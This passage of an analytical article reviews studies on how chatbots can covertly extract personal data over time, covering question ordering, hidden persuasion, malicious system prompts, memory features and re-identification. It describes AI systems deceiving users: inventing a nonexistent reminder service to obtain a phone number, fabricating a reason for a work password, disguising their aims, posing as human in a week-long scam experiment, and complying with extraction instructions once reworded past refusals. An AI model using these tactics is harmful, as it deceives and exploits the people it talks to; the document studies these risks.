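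The reason seems to be that people judge a question against the ones before it. A question about drinking will probably seem mild to someone who has just answered one about her sex life, but it may seem intrusive after ten questions about films and food. A further study by Acquisti and colleagues supports this explanation, finding that the order of the questions changed how intrusive people thought they were. This implies that weeks of harmless talk with a chatbot could make a sensitive question stand out more.

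Themistocleous and colleagues then ran a larger test and got the result Moon would have expected. They asked 1,276 people in Britain 18 questions on topics such as travel, drug use, medical conditions and number of sexual partners. People could decline to answer any question. Those who got the easy questions first answered 93.89% of the 18, compared with 91.42% for a random order and 89.75% for the most intrusive first. That works out to about 1.1 refusals per person with the easy questions first and 1.8 with the most intrusive first. The gain is modest, and it comes from a survey that took around 15 minutes.

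It isn't clear why the two results conflict, but at least two explanations are plausible. Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer as a disclosure, including a denial, whereas Acquisti and colleagues looked at whether people admitted to sensitive things. Many participants in the newer study may also have been on their guard, because they read that the questions came from a company whose main activity was acquiring personal information. Acquisti and colleagues had found that the effect of question order changes when people are thinking about privacy from the start. If that explains the conflict, the best order for drawing out information depends on how suspicious the person already is, and a trusting user of a friendly app might be more like the people in the older survey.

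The evidence for gradually asking more personal questions as a general rule is weak. One careful series of studies found that this approach worked worst, while another found that it worked slightly better than the alternatives. In both cases, participants answered the questions within a single survey rather than over a long relationship.

In the newer study, Themistocleous and colleagues also found that reciprocity doesn't work with just any information. Before each question, some participants got a reason for it, for example that the company wanted to know how often they travelled so it could send them cheaper offers. Others got an irrelevant fact about the company, such as the number of countries in which it operated. People who got reasons answered 93.25% of the questions. Those who got irrelevant facts answered 90.88%, no better than the 91.95% among people who got no statement at all.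 Moon's computer may have done better because its remark about wasted potential was related to its question about disappointment.

The paper also concludes that reciprocity works best when the easy questions come first, but its supporting figures are weak. Among people who were given reasons, those asked the easy questions first answered 95.15% of the questions, against 91.79% for those asked the hardest first. The paper gives a probability of 0.006 that chance would produce such a gap, but the test statistic printed beside it implies a probability of about 0.11, and the confidence interval includes zero difference.

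People answered slightly more questions when the company said why it wanted the information, which suggests that asking outright can work better when the purpose is stated. A chatbot could use this finding honestly, by explaining its questions, or dishonestly, by inventing explanations that users would have little chance of checking.

Telling people that most others had answered worked about as well as starting with the easy questions. Participants answered 93.97% of the questions when told that more than 90% of others had disclosed the information, and 89.43% when told that fewer than 45% had. The figures they were told were fictional. Acquisti and colleagues had found this "herding" effect in an earlier survey.

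### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Fifteen-minute surveys can't show what a chatbot might achieve over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for eight weeks, but they measured opinions rather than disclosure. Their experiment is still useful here because it compared a slow, hidden attempt at influence with an open one.

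Researchers built their own chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it, then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

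Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden argument's effect did not clearly grow from week to week.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few openings. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations in its group, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject connected with jobs and money and later added features to encourage talk about the economy. Four in ten people never encountered the argument. But even those who did shifted their views by only about 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument more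 than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Average trust in the chatbot also rose only slightly as people became familiar with it, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month. The hidden arguments seemed to work better on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Slow elicitation may still work even though slow persuasion failed in the experiment. A chatbot can fit a personal question into most conversations about someone's life, while basic income seldom comes up. The person may not mind saying where she works, whereas changing her mind means overcoming a view she already holds. A fact she has stated also stays in the record, while her opinion can drift back. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a small covert effort must add up to a large effect if it is repeated for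 long enough.

The results on suspicion probably carry over better. Although the chatbot was instructed to be subtle, its users were somewhat more likely than others to say it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't detectably use it less during the experiment, but Velez and colleagues were paying them for at least ten conversations a week. A companion app that asked a few too many personal questions might lose users in the same way, and its operator wouldn't be paying them to stay.

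### Is it the slowness that works?

The parts of a gradual approach that have experimental support mostly concern how the questioner behaves. Appearing to know things already has the best evidence, at least in interviews, although studies nearly always tested it together with Scharff's other tactics. Reciprocity has some support, provided that what the chatbot offers is relevant to what it asks. Rapport is harder to judge because the experiments don't isolate the effect of friendliness, which is one of the five Scharff tactics. All of these can fit into one conversation, so they give an elicitor little reason to wait.

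The benefit of waiting is largely an assumption. The nearest tests with personal data come from sign-up forms. *A digital foot-in-the-door* (Ilany-Tzur and Fink) and *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people disclose more when a company spreads its requests over several pages, which take only minutes to complete. A proper test would have the same chatbot ask two groups the same questions, one group in a single conversation and the other over two months. It would then count the facts obtained, the refusals, and the people who left.

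Asking gradually could be much less effective if many users leave before they are asked. If 5% of users delete an app each week, only about 54% remain after 12 weeks. If 40% of users would answer a sensitive question on the first day, an operator who waits 12 weeks would need to build enough rapport that about 74% of the remaining users answer it, just to get the same number of answers.

An operator might still prefer to ask gradually to avoid alarming users. An operator who waits also learns facts without asking for them, as when the woman in Lancaster named her medicine to find out whether she could drink alcohol.

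## How much can a chatbot built to extract data obtain?

A chatbot instructed to collect personal information can learn basic facts such as age, job and country from most people in a single conversation. With more elaborate instructions, it can often obtain financial or medical information too. But the experiments that show this used paid volunteers and short conversations. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a chatbot tried to extract personal data from the same people for months. The evidence on longer relationships comes from experiments that measured trust instead of disclosure, or that used chatbots with no instructions to extract anything.

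### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

In their trial at King's College London, Zhan and colleagues tested how much personal information an operator could obtain just by writing a system prompt. They wrote four prompts and combined each with three freely available language models to make 12 chatbots.

The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every reply. The user-benefit chatbot had instructions to address the user's request first and then ask for something personal, because people often accept some loss of privacy in return for a service. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judging and promised confidentiality. The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to hold a conversation. All the models refused when the researchers told them plainly to collect personal data, but they complied when the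 researchers reworded the system prompt.

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid each $4 for about 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to one chatbot and let people talk about whatever they liked. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and learned its real purpose only at the end. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer to every survey question. This left 502 people, with 40 to 45 per chatbot.

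Software then searched every conversation for 103 categories of personal data, from names to credit card numbers, and its results agreed well with a human coder's. All three malicious strategies obtained significantly more data than the benign chatbot, which got almost none from most people. The benign chatbot also made few or no requests for personal data in 84.9% of its conversations.

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often. Zhan and colleagues suggest that people may have been more careful with these facts or the chatbots may have asked for them less. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

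### The friendliest chatbot didn't obtain the most

In this trial, the direct and user-benefit chatbots each obtained significantly more items of data than the sympathetic, or reciprocal, chatbot, which did better on trust and accuracy. King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) and the paper's abstract both describe the reciprocal strategy as the most effective, which is easy to misread as meaning that it extracted the most data.

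| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Verified cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most (no significant difference from user-benefit) | 33.6% | 16 of 40 |
| User-benefit | Most (no significant difference from direct) | 19% | 17 of 40 |
| Reciprocal | Less than these two, but more than benign | None reported | 4 of 40 |
| Benign | Close to nothing for most people | Not given | 3 of 40 |

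The researchers took a random 70 of the participants who admitted giving false data and compared what they had told the chatbot with what they had told Prolific, which keeps records of age, gender, country and a few other details. They could check the answers in 41 cases, and in 40 of these the person had given something false. Of those 40 cases, 16 involved the direct chatbot, 17 the user-benefit one, 4 the reciprocal one and 3 the benign one.

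These percentages show how the false answers were divided among the chatbots, not how often people lied to each one. People told the benign chatbot so little that three false answers could be a fairly large share of what they told it. The comparison among the malicious chatbots is more informative, because all three asked for personal data about equally often. The questionnaire results are consistent with that comparison. People who had talked to the reciprocal chatbot were no more likely to report giving false data than people who had talked to the benign one. They also trusted their chatbot about as much and found its questions about as relevant and justified.

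Whether an operator would prefer the reciprocal chatbot depends on what the data is for. Suppose a direct chatbot collects ten facts about someone, three of them false, and a reciprocal chatbot collects seven true ones. Both have obtained seven true facts, but the direct chatbot's operator doesn't know which of the ten are true. An advertiser might not mind, but a fraudster who plans to impersonate the person's bank probably would, since one wrong detail could expose the fraud.

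People seem to have trusted the reciprocal chatbot partly because its questions followed from what they had just said. One participant told a user-benefit chatbot about a possible change of job. It asked sensible questions about the participant's current job and colleagues, but then asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the original request to return to the topic. Another felt "interrogated" by a direct chatbot. Some people told these chatbots they were giving made-up names, or gave a continent instead of a country.

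A few participants also found the reciprocal chatbot's stories about other people's experiences inauthentic, and one asked why an AI needed to know such things. Nobody complained about its supportive manner, so an operator could presumably keep that manner without the stories.

Gradual elicitation depends on people coming back. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might return the next day, but someone who felt interrogated probably wouldn't. Within a few sessions, the reciprocal chatbot could therefore have learned more in total than the direct one, despite learning less in the first. This is a guess, because the trial ended after one conversation.

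### "Up to 12.5 times more"

According to the press release, malicious chatbots can lead people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The figure doesn't appear in the text of the paper, and the press release doesn't specify which groups it compares. It seems to compare the malicious chatbot that obtained the most information with a benign one.

If that is right, the figure depends heavily on how little the benign chatbot learned, so it is a poor measure of how much people revealed. Suppose a malicious chatbot obtains five facts from the average person. If the benign chatbot obtains 0.4, the malicious one obtains 12.5 times as many. If the benign chatbot obtains 0.8, the ratio falls to 6.25, even though the malicious chatbot still obtains five.

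Sympathy is unlikely to have produced the 12.5-fold increase, since the other two malicious strategies obtained more data than the reciprocal one. Readers of the press release may assume otherwise because it also calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective.

### A chatbot compared with a form

Companies already collect personal data with web forms, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would obtain more. They showed a form to 50 new participants, who believed they were about to talk to a chatbot. The form asked for 14 details, including age, income and religion, and had an open question for anything else. The researchers told participants that answering would make the conversation more personal, but that they could leave out any or all of the information.

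Only 12 of the 50 people (24%) disclosed anything. The researchers compared this group with users of the two most successful of the 12 chatbots, both of which ran on the largest model. With the user-benefit version, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed personal information, and with the reciprocal version, 40 of 43 (93%) did.

The gap between the form and the chatbots is too wide to be due to chance, but it has several possible causes. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, and the chatbots had no equivalent. The form also asked for everything before participants had received anything in return. The people who saw the form were in a separate study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a form or a chatbot.

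Zhan and colleagues also report that more than 80% of chatbot users responded to all individual requests for data, compared with 6% of form users. The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim, because the two figures measure different things. People answered, on average, 84% of the personal questions from the user-benefit chatbot and 88% of those from the reciprocal one, while the 6% is the proportion of people who completed the entire form. Someone who filled in 13 of the 14 fields would not be counted in the 6%, despite answering about 93% of the questions.

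The chatbots' clearest advantage over the form was the kind of information they obtained. Three people used the form's open field, for example to say that they liked country music. More than 90% of the people in the two chatbot groups revealed something that the form had no specific field for, such as health problems or details about their families. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice. After it asked how the couple had met, the participant described getting together as teenagers, their plans for an August wedding, and a mother who still opposed the relationship. This answer included information about someone who had never used the chatbot.

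The form didn't produce reliable data either. All three people who completed every field gave false information, and so did one of the other nine.

### The model that stopped asking

Llama 3 70B, the largest of the three language models, obtained significantly more data than Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. It often asked several personal questions in one reply. People noticed this, and one participant told it that most people ask one question at a time. Participants were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as significantly riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller models.

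Mistral 7B obtained the least personal data. It usually asked for data within the first two or three exchanges and then stopped following its instructions. Once a participant asked it a question, it just answered. The averages for each strategy include this model, and one that kept following its instructions would presumably have obtained more.

This weakness might matter less over a long relationship. Each session begins with the system prompt, so a model that stops asking personal questions after three exchanges would ask a few more at the start of the next session. Users might find this unplanned spacing less alarming than many questions in one sitting.

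### Aiming at one kind of fact

The King's College London chatbots collected whatever personal information people gave them. Obtaining one particular kind, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, is harder. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they built for this purpose at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It goes through a loop before each reply.

It first estimates the user's state. A language model reads the conversation and scores, from 0 to 1, how willing the user seems to disclose personal information and how precise their disclosures are. The threshold for a high score is 0.7.

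The scores determine which of four strategies the chatbot uses:

- **Willing and precise users** get relaxed conversation that moves from a comfortable subject towards the sensitive one.
- **Precise but unwilling users** get a false assumption about themselves, which they may correct, much as in the Scharff technique.
- **Willing but vague users** hear about what other people do or share, which gives them an example to follow.
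- **Users who are neither willing nor precise** get a misleading reason to disclose something.

Before sending the reply, the system assesses how intrusive it would seem and uses a language model to rewrite it so that its purpose is less noticeable.

The Tsinghua researchers tested this on 84 people in November 2024, most of them university students. Each person had nine conversations about studying, work and everyday life, which took about 50 minutes on average. Some participants talked to a chatbot that used the full loop. Others talked to one that always used the same strategy, or to one that picked one of the four at random each time. The baseline chatbot used none of the strategies, but like the others, it was instructed to obtain personal information and rewrote its replies to hide this.

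The study's three best-known percentages measure different things:

- **54.8%** is the share of baseline conversations in which people disclosed any personal information at all, whether or not it was the kind the chatbot was after. With the strategies, this rose to 97.3%.
- **205.4%** is the relative increase in conversations that produced at least one item of the targeted kind. The share rose from 20.2% with the baseline to 61.7% with the strategies, so it roughly tripled.
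- **73.3%** is the share of conversations in which the full loop obtained a targeted item.

Where the paper reports the 73.3%, however, it gives the baseline as 32.7% instead of 20.2%, and does not explain the difference. Measured from 32.7%, the rise to 61.7% would be about 89%, not 205.4%. The paper also reports that telling users about other people obtained a targeted item in 53.5% of conversations, but an average of only 0.31 targeted items per conversation. These two figures can't both be right as described, because if more than half the conversations produced at least one item, the average must be above 0.5.

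The groups were also small. Seven versions of the chatbot were each tested with and without a particular target, so an even split would have put only six people in each group. A couple of unusually open or reserved people could have changed a group's result considerably.

It is also unclear how much the loop itself contributed. Always using a misleading reason worked in 63.3% of conversations, and choosing a strategy at random worked in 56.8%. The full loop obtained 1.02 targeted items per conversation, barely more than the 0.96 obtained by either the misleading reason or relaxed conversation. A fraudster might get most of the benefit from one simple strategy.

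The results are more troubling when the chatbot sought a particular kind of information. When it sought medical or health information, it obtained some in about 55% of conversations, compared with 20% when it had no particular target. For financial information, the figures were about 60% and 18%. For information that could help someone get into an account, they were 43.7% and zero. These conversations averaged about six turns. A chatbot like this might well have learned about the Lancaster woman's illness on her first day, before she asked about alcohol.

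In one conversation, a student wanted help with time management before exams. After giving reasonable advice, the chatbot offered a reminder service that didn't exist and got the student's phone number. In another, it invented a reason for needing someone's work password. The person refused because of company policy, and the chatbot dropped the subject and went back to the task.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation, but their evidence is mostly indirect. People rated the full loop no worse than the baseline for usability, trust and satisfaction, and rated it higher when the chatbot had no particular target. Many thought its questions were necessary for good advice, and one found it hard to refuse such an enthusiastic chatbot. But someone can be satisfied with a chatbot and still suspect that it is asking too much. The King's College London researchers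 asked people about this, and they did notice it with the direct and user-benefit chatbots.

The Tsinghua researchers also didn't check whether the disclosures were true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but people in the King's College London trial often lied to the pushier chatbots, so some of these disclosures may have been false.

The attack seemed to work equally well with small and large models, but GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, wrote all the replies that users saw. The smaller models only estimated the user's state, chose the strategy and did the rewriting. The result therefore doesn't show that someone could run the whole attack on a small model.

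### A week of friendly messages

Neither of these studies followed anyone for longer than a short series of conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying a lasting relationship, although their subject was romance-baiting scams. In these scams, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment.

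The researchers told participants that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI agent instructed to deny being one. Every day, the agent received summaries of the previous days' conversations and the last 20 messages, so it could refer to what the participant had said. It also made typing mistakes, waited before replying, and sometimes sent a message first. Both partners followed a week-long plan for building trust, based on real scammers' methods but without romance.

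Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI significantly more than the human partner and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's.

These percentages are sometimes useful as a measure of trust, but they don't measure how much personal data either partner obtained. Installing an app is a single favour, and nobody counted disclosures. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their jobs after six hours of training. They may have had less time for the chats and shown less enthusiasm than a real scammer or a machine.

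The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, even when it makes obvious mistakes. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuse that it was forgetful that day. Few participants became suspicious during the week, and nearly all of those who did convinced themselves they were wrong. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

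Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. One trafficking victim said workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then used these facts to decide whether the person was worth more effort.

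These scammers asked such questions early, when asking could pass as ordinary curiosity about a new acquaintance, and spent the following weeks building enough trust to ask for money. Most of the facts on their list resemble those the King's College London chatbots obtained in a single conversation. A patient operator may therefore gain little by delaying the basic questions, and may need a long relationship only for facts that people would hesitate to tell a stranger.

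### Longer trials without any instruction to extract

Two studies from 2026 lasted longer or simulated more sessions, but their chatbots had no instructions to collect personal data. These studies help show how much a relationship by itself adds to disclosure.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots that gave relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations, some received a profile based on a survey, and some started fresh each day. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed data from the 992 people who completed all five sessions.

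The number of personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.16 a day among people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, and by about 0.25 a day among those whose chatbot did. By the fifth day, the difference comes to roughly 0.4 disclosures per conversation, which is small compared with the average of about three. However, the trial directly compared chatbots with and without memory, which the experiment with the InteLLA voice agent could not do.

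The result is still tentative. The researchers hadn't planned the disclosure counts as one of their main tests and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. Average disclosure over the week was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each day also had its own topic, so some of the overall rise may reflect the later topics, although they wouldn't explain why disclosure rose more steeply with memory.

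People in the memory group didn't report disclosing more than other participants did. If the difference in the counts is real, they didn't notice it, which fits the finding that people questioned with the Scharff technique underestimate how much they have revealed.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated a much longer series of conversations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They created 300 artificial users from anonymised US census responses. A language model played each user and asked an assistant for help in 80 sessions. The assistant could consult a memory of earlier sessions in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The researchers kept a full record of both versions, then ran the model again on that record to measure how many of 24 personal attributes, such as income, occupation and disability, it could correctly infer.

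By the later sessions, the records from assistants with memory revealed more about the users than the records from assistants without it, and the gap generally kept growing. But with one of the four models tested, memory made the records less revealing for about the first half of the simulation, because the conversations were shorter. A trial lasting a few days could therefore miss the effect or even find the opposite.

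The assistants with memory learned more while asking fewer open questions. They asked an open question in 10.7% of their replies, compared with 14.2% for assistants without memory. The assistants with memory also carried over something about the user from an earlier session in 38.1% of their replies, often as an assumption. An assistant might plan around a user's changing shifts, and the user would confirm the shifts and add a detail about the job. After the assistant's first reply in a session, users stated or confirmed an exact attribute in 18.5% of their messages to assistants with memory and 12.1% of their messages to assistants without it.

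No one had told these assistants to extract anything, so an operator who wanted data could presumably use the same process on purpose. Simulated users may be more agreeable than real ones, though. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who were told not to state their personal attributes and used an assistant with memory on in some sessions and off in others. For every participant, the model inferred more new attributes in the sessions with memory. This supports the simulation's results, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect would be.

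### From one sitting to several months

It's hard to say whether a malicious chatbot would do better or worse with ordinary users than with these participants. Paid participants have a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that annoys them. Zhan and colleagues excluded 30 people who had barely talked to theirs. Outside an experiment, those people would delete the app after disclosing almost nothing. Participants may also have been more open because they trusted the university running the study.

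On the other hand, participants had little reason to tell the truth, since they lost nothing by inventing an age for a research chatbot. A real user who wants advice about her medicine has to name the right one. Real users might therefore disclose less to a pushy chatbot, but a larger share of what they told a helpful one would probably be true.

The models tested are now old. The King's College London trial used Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the Tsinghua study used GPT-4o, and the chatbot in the week-long friendship ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models are better at following instructions through long conversations, so they are less likely to stop asking after three exchanges. They may also be more likely to refuse instructions to extract data, but an operator can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

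A longer relationship would also change what is left to learn. A chatbot that obtains a person's age and home town on the first day gains nothing by asking again. After that, each new fact is likely to be either more trivial or more sensitive. The number of facts obtained per session could fall over the months even as the record became more damaging.

False answers might become less of an obstacle over a long relationship. It's easy to keep using a false name, but harder to stay consistent about an invented job through months of conversations about work. A chatbot that stores everything could compare later remarks with earlier ones and flag doubtful answers for the operator. None of the trials lasted long enough to test this.

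Part of the reason is ethical. Gressel and colleagues limited their experiment to seven days because participants might become attached to a partner who didn't exist. A months-long extraction trial would have to deceive participants for much longer while collecting facts that could hurt them. The eight-week persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that researchers can run a long covert trial, but slightly changing someone's view of basic income is less risky than building a file on their health and finances.

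## How do scattered remarks add up to a profile?

The woman in Lancaster made her four remarks in different weeks, and each was about something else. They become a profile only if the service keeps them, compares them and works out what they imply. A memory feature stores them, and language models have become very good at comparing them and working out what they imply.

### From a remark to a stored memory

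A typical memory system saves information during the conversation. When the woman names her hospital while asking for help with an email, the model, or a second model running alongside it, checks the message for anything that could be useful later. If it finds something, it writes a short statement, such as "User works at a hospital in Lancaster". In ChatGPT, the model sends this statement to a tool called "bio", which can also change or delete earlier statements. The service stores the statement under the user's account, separately from the transcript.

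In a later session, the service must give the model the relevant statements. It can supply all of them if there are only a few, but it usually searches by meaning if there are many. Software converts each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's new message, finds the stored statements whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the message.

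If the woman asks for a recipe, a statement about her Crohn's disease may well be among the closest matches, because both have to do with food. The search measures only how related two texts are, not whether she would want the chatbot to mention her illness.

### What ChatGPT saves

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT saved about its users. Eighty regular users requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. In the conversations that produced these entries, ChatGPT saved something for about one message in 11.

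Users seldom asked ChatGPT to save these entries. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found that users had requested only 84 entries, or 4%. The search words listed in the paper are all English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages, so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, such as religion and, most commonly, health. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rules, which said as of January 2026 that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. Seven percent of 2,050 is about 144 entries, so even if all 84 requests had concerned specially protected data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 such entries without being asked.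 These figures are approximate, because a language model labelled the entries and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

Just over half of the entries (52%) described a user's state of mind, most often something the user wanted. One entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. That might not count as health data under data protection law, but it would probably be more useful to a fraudster than the user's age.

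Most entries ChatGPT saved were faithful to what users had written. A language model acting as judge rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Some entries that seemed unsupported came from uploaded files the judge wasn't given.

ChatGPT's memory also holds only part of what a user has told it. Dash and colleagues built imitations of its memory tool and ran them on about 13,600 messages, most of which had produced no memory in ChatGPT. Between 32% and 35% of the resulting entries contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own entries. The researchers had first removed messages that contained no personal data and had produced no memory, which probably raised the share of sensitive entries. Even so, a user whose saved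 memories reveal little may still have sensitive information in her transcripts. The participants had each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, though, so an occasional user would have disclosed much less.

### Bringing up the past uninvited

A chatbot that has stored a user's illness doesn't have to mention it. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots bring up sensitive information when they don't need it. It used 2,400 harmless requests written for ten fictional people, each with a history of earlier conversations that contained one marked sensitive disclosure. Every request could be answered well without the disclosure. In one case, a user who likes painting and cycling wants ideas for a quiet Saturday that will help them "feel like myself again". The history also mentions a gender transition and a support group. Suggesting a bike ride would be a good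 use of memory, but suggesting that the user reconnect with the LGBTQ community would bring up a private subject in response to an everyday phrase.

Four models answered every request under five conditions. They had no memory, the full history, or up to five entries from one of three memory systems. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the 48,000 replies for how much they used earlier information the user hadn't asked for. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect severity as well as frequency, so a score of 70 doesn't mean 70% of the replies were intrusive.

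| Model | Without memory | With memory (lowest to highest) | One memory system plus an instruction to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 8.9 to 26.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 51.3 to 72.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 57.4 to 83.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 69.7 to 82.2 | 0.1 |

The memory systems returned the marked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases. The scores were about as high in the remaining cases, where the models used other sensitive material from the histories. When the only available memory was an ordinary preference, the scores were 2.0 or below.

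Adding one sentence that called for restraint brought the scores back to almost zero, so the models can evidently hold back, though most didn't by default. An operator who wants users to return to painful subjects may therefore only need to leave that sentence out.

When the user invited the assistant to draw on earlier conversations, the models used the marked disclosure more, but they also brought in more of the surrounding history than the request called for.

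These scores would be a poor estimate of how often a real assistant is tactless, because every history contained something sensitive and Xu and colleagues applied a deliberately strict rule that some users wouldn't want. The judge also came from the same family as the model that did best. But human annotators agreed with the judge on 92.1% of a sample of 600 replies, and memory also raised the score in every comparison when a second judge, from a different company, did the scoring.

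An uninvited reminder matters for elicitation mainly because it can prompt the user to reveal more. A user reminded of her illness may tell the chatbot more about it, much as the simulated users did in the study by Kaneko and colleagues.

### How many facts single out one person?

A fact helps to identify someone by ruling other people out. How much it narrows the search is usually measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. A fact that is true of one person in *N* is worth log₂ *N* bits, and the bits from independent facts add up. Singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 32.9 bits.

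| Fact | True of about one person in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Full date of birth, within an 80-year range | 29,000 | 14.8 |
| Home in a particular town of 50,000 | 164,000 | 17.3 |

Together, these come to just over 33 bits, which is enough in theory to single out one person in the world but doesn't guarantee that a particular person is unique. The three facts allow about 9.6 billion combinations, so each combination fits 0.86 people on average. Some fit nobody, and others fit two or three people. By this arithmetic, only about 42% of the town's residents would have a sex and date of birth that no one else there shares.

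One more ordinary fact, such as a workplace, is usually enough to single someone out. If 500 of the residents work at the local hospital, about 99% of them are the only hospital employee from the town with their sex and date of birth.

The calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over the possible birth dates and that knowing one fact doesn't change the odds of another. Neither assumption is quite true. There are fewer people aged 90 than aged 30, and age and sex are related because women live longer than men. The blog post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* acknowledges such problems when it estimates that an American's ZIP code, sex and date of birth together provide 29.7 bits. Identifying one person in the US population takes between 28 and 29 bits, so again the three facts should be roughly enough.

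*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from 1990 census data that the combination of ZIP code, gender and full date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used the 2000 census and found 63% by ZIP code and 14.8% by county.

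Golle's method is easy to follow. The census gives people's ages but not their birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If *n* people of the same sex and age live in one ZIP code, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

For the median American under 50, *n* was about 200, which gives 58%.

Golle applied the same method to the 1990 census and got 61%, so population change doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. Part of the gap may come from the 1990 data, which gave only coarse age groups by ZIP code. Golle's lower figure is probably safer, since the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. By either estimate, most Americans have a unique combination of three facts that few would consider secret.

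ZIP code, sex and year of birth together single out only 0.2% of Americans, far fewer than when the full date of birth is known. But a chatbot user can reveal her full date of birth without stating it, by mentioning in March that she is 34 and in October that today is her birthday.

Singling someone out doesn't reveal her name. That requires another source that lists the same facts with a name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, date of birth and sex, so she could use it to put names to anonymous hospital records that included the last three. Nobody sells a list of Lancaster residents by illness and partner's first name, and until recently that lack protected people who revealed themselves only in conversation.

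### Facts the user never stated

A language model can also infer facts that are missing from the record. In an early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. In an example based on their data, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

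GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, including 86% of locations but only 62.5% of incomes. After software had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations. The researchers had produced the reference answers by reading the comments, sometimes using a search engine, so the figures measure how closely GPT-4 matched careful human readers, who could be wrong. GPT-4 did the work about 240 times faster than those readers, at a hundredth of the cost.

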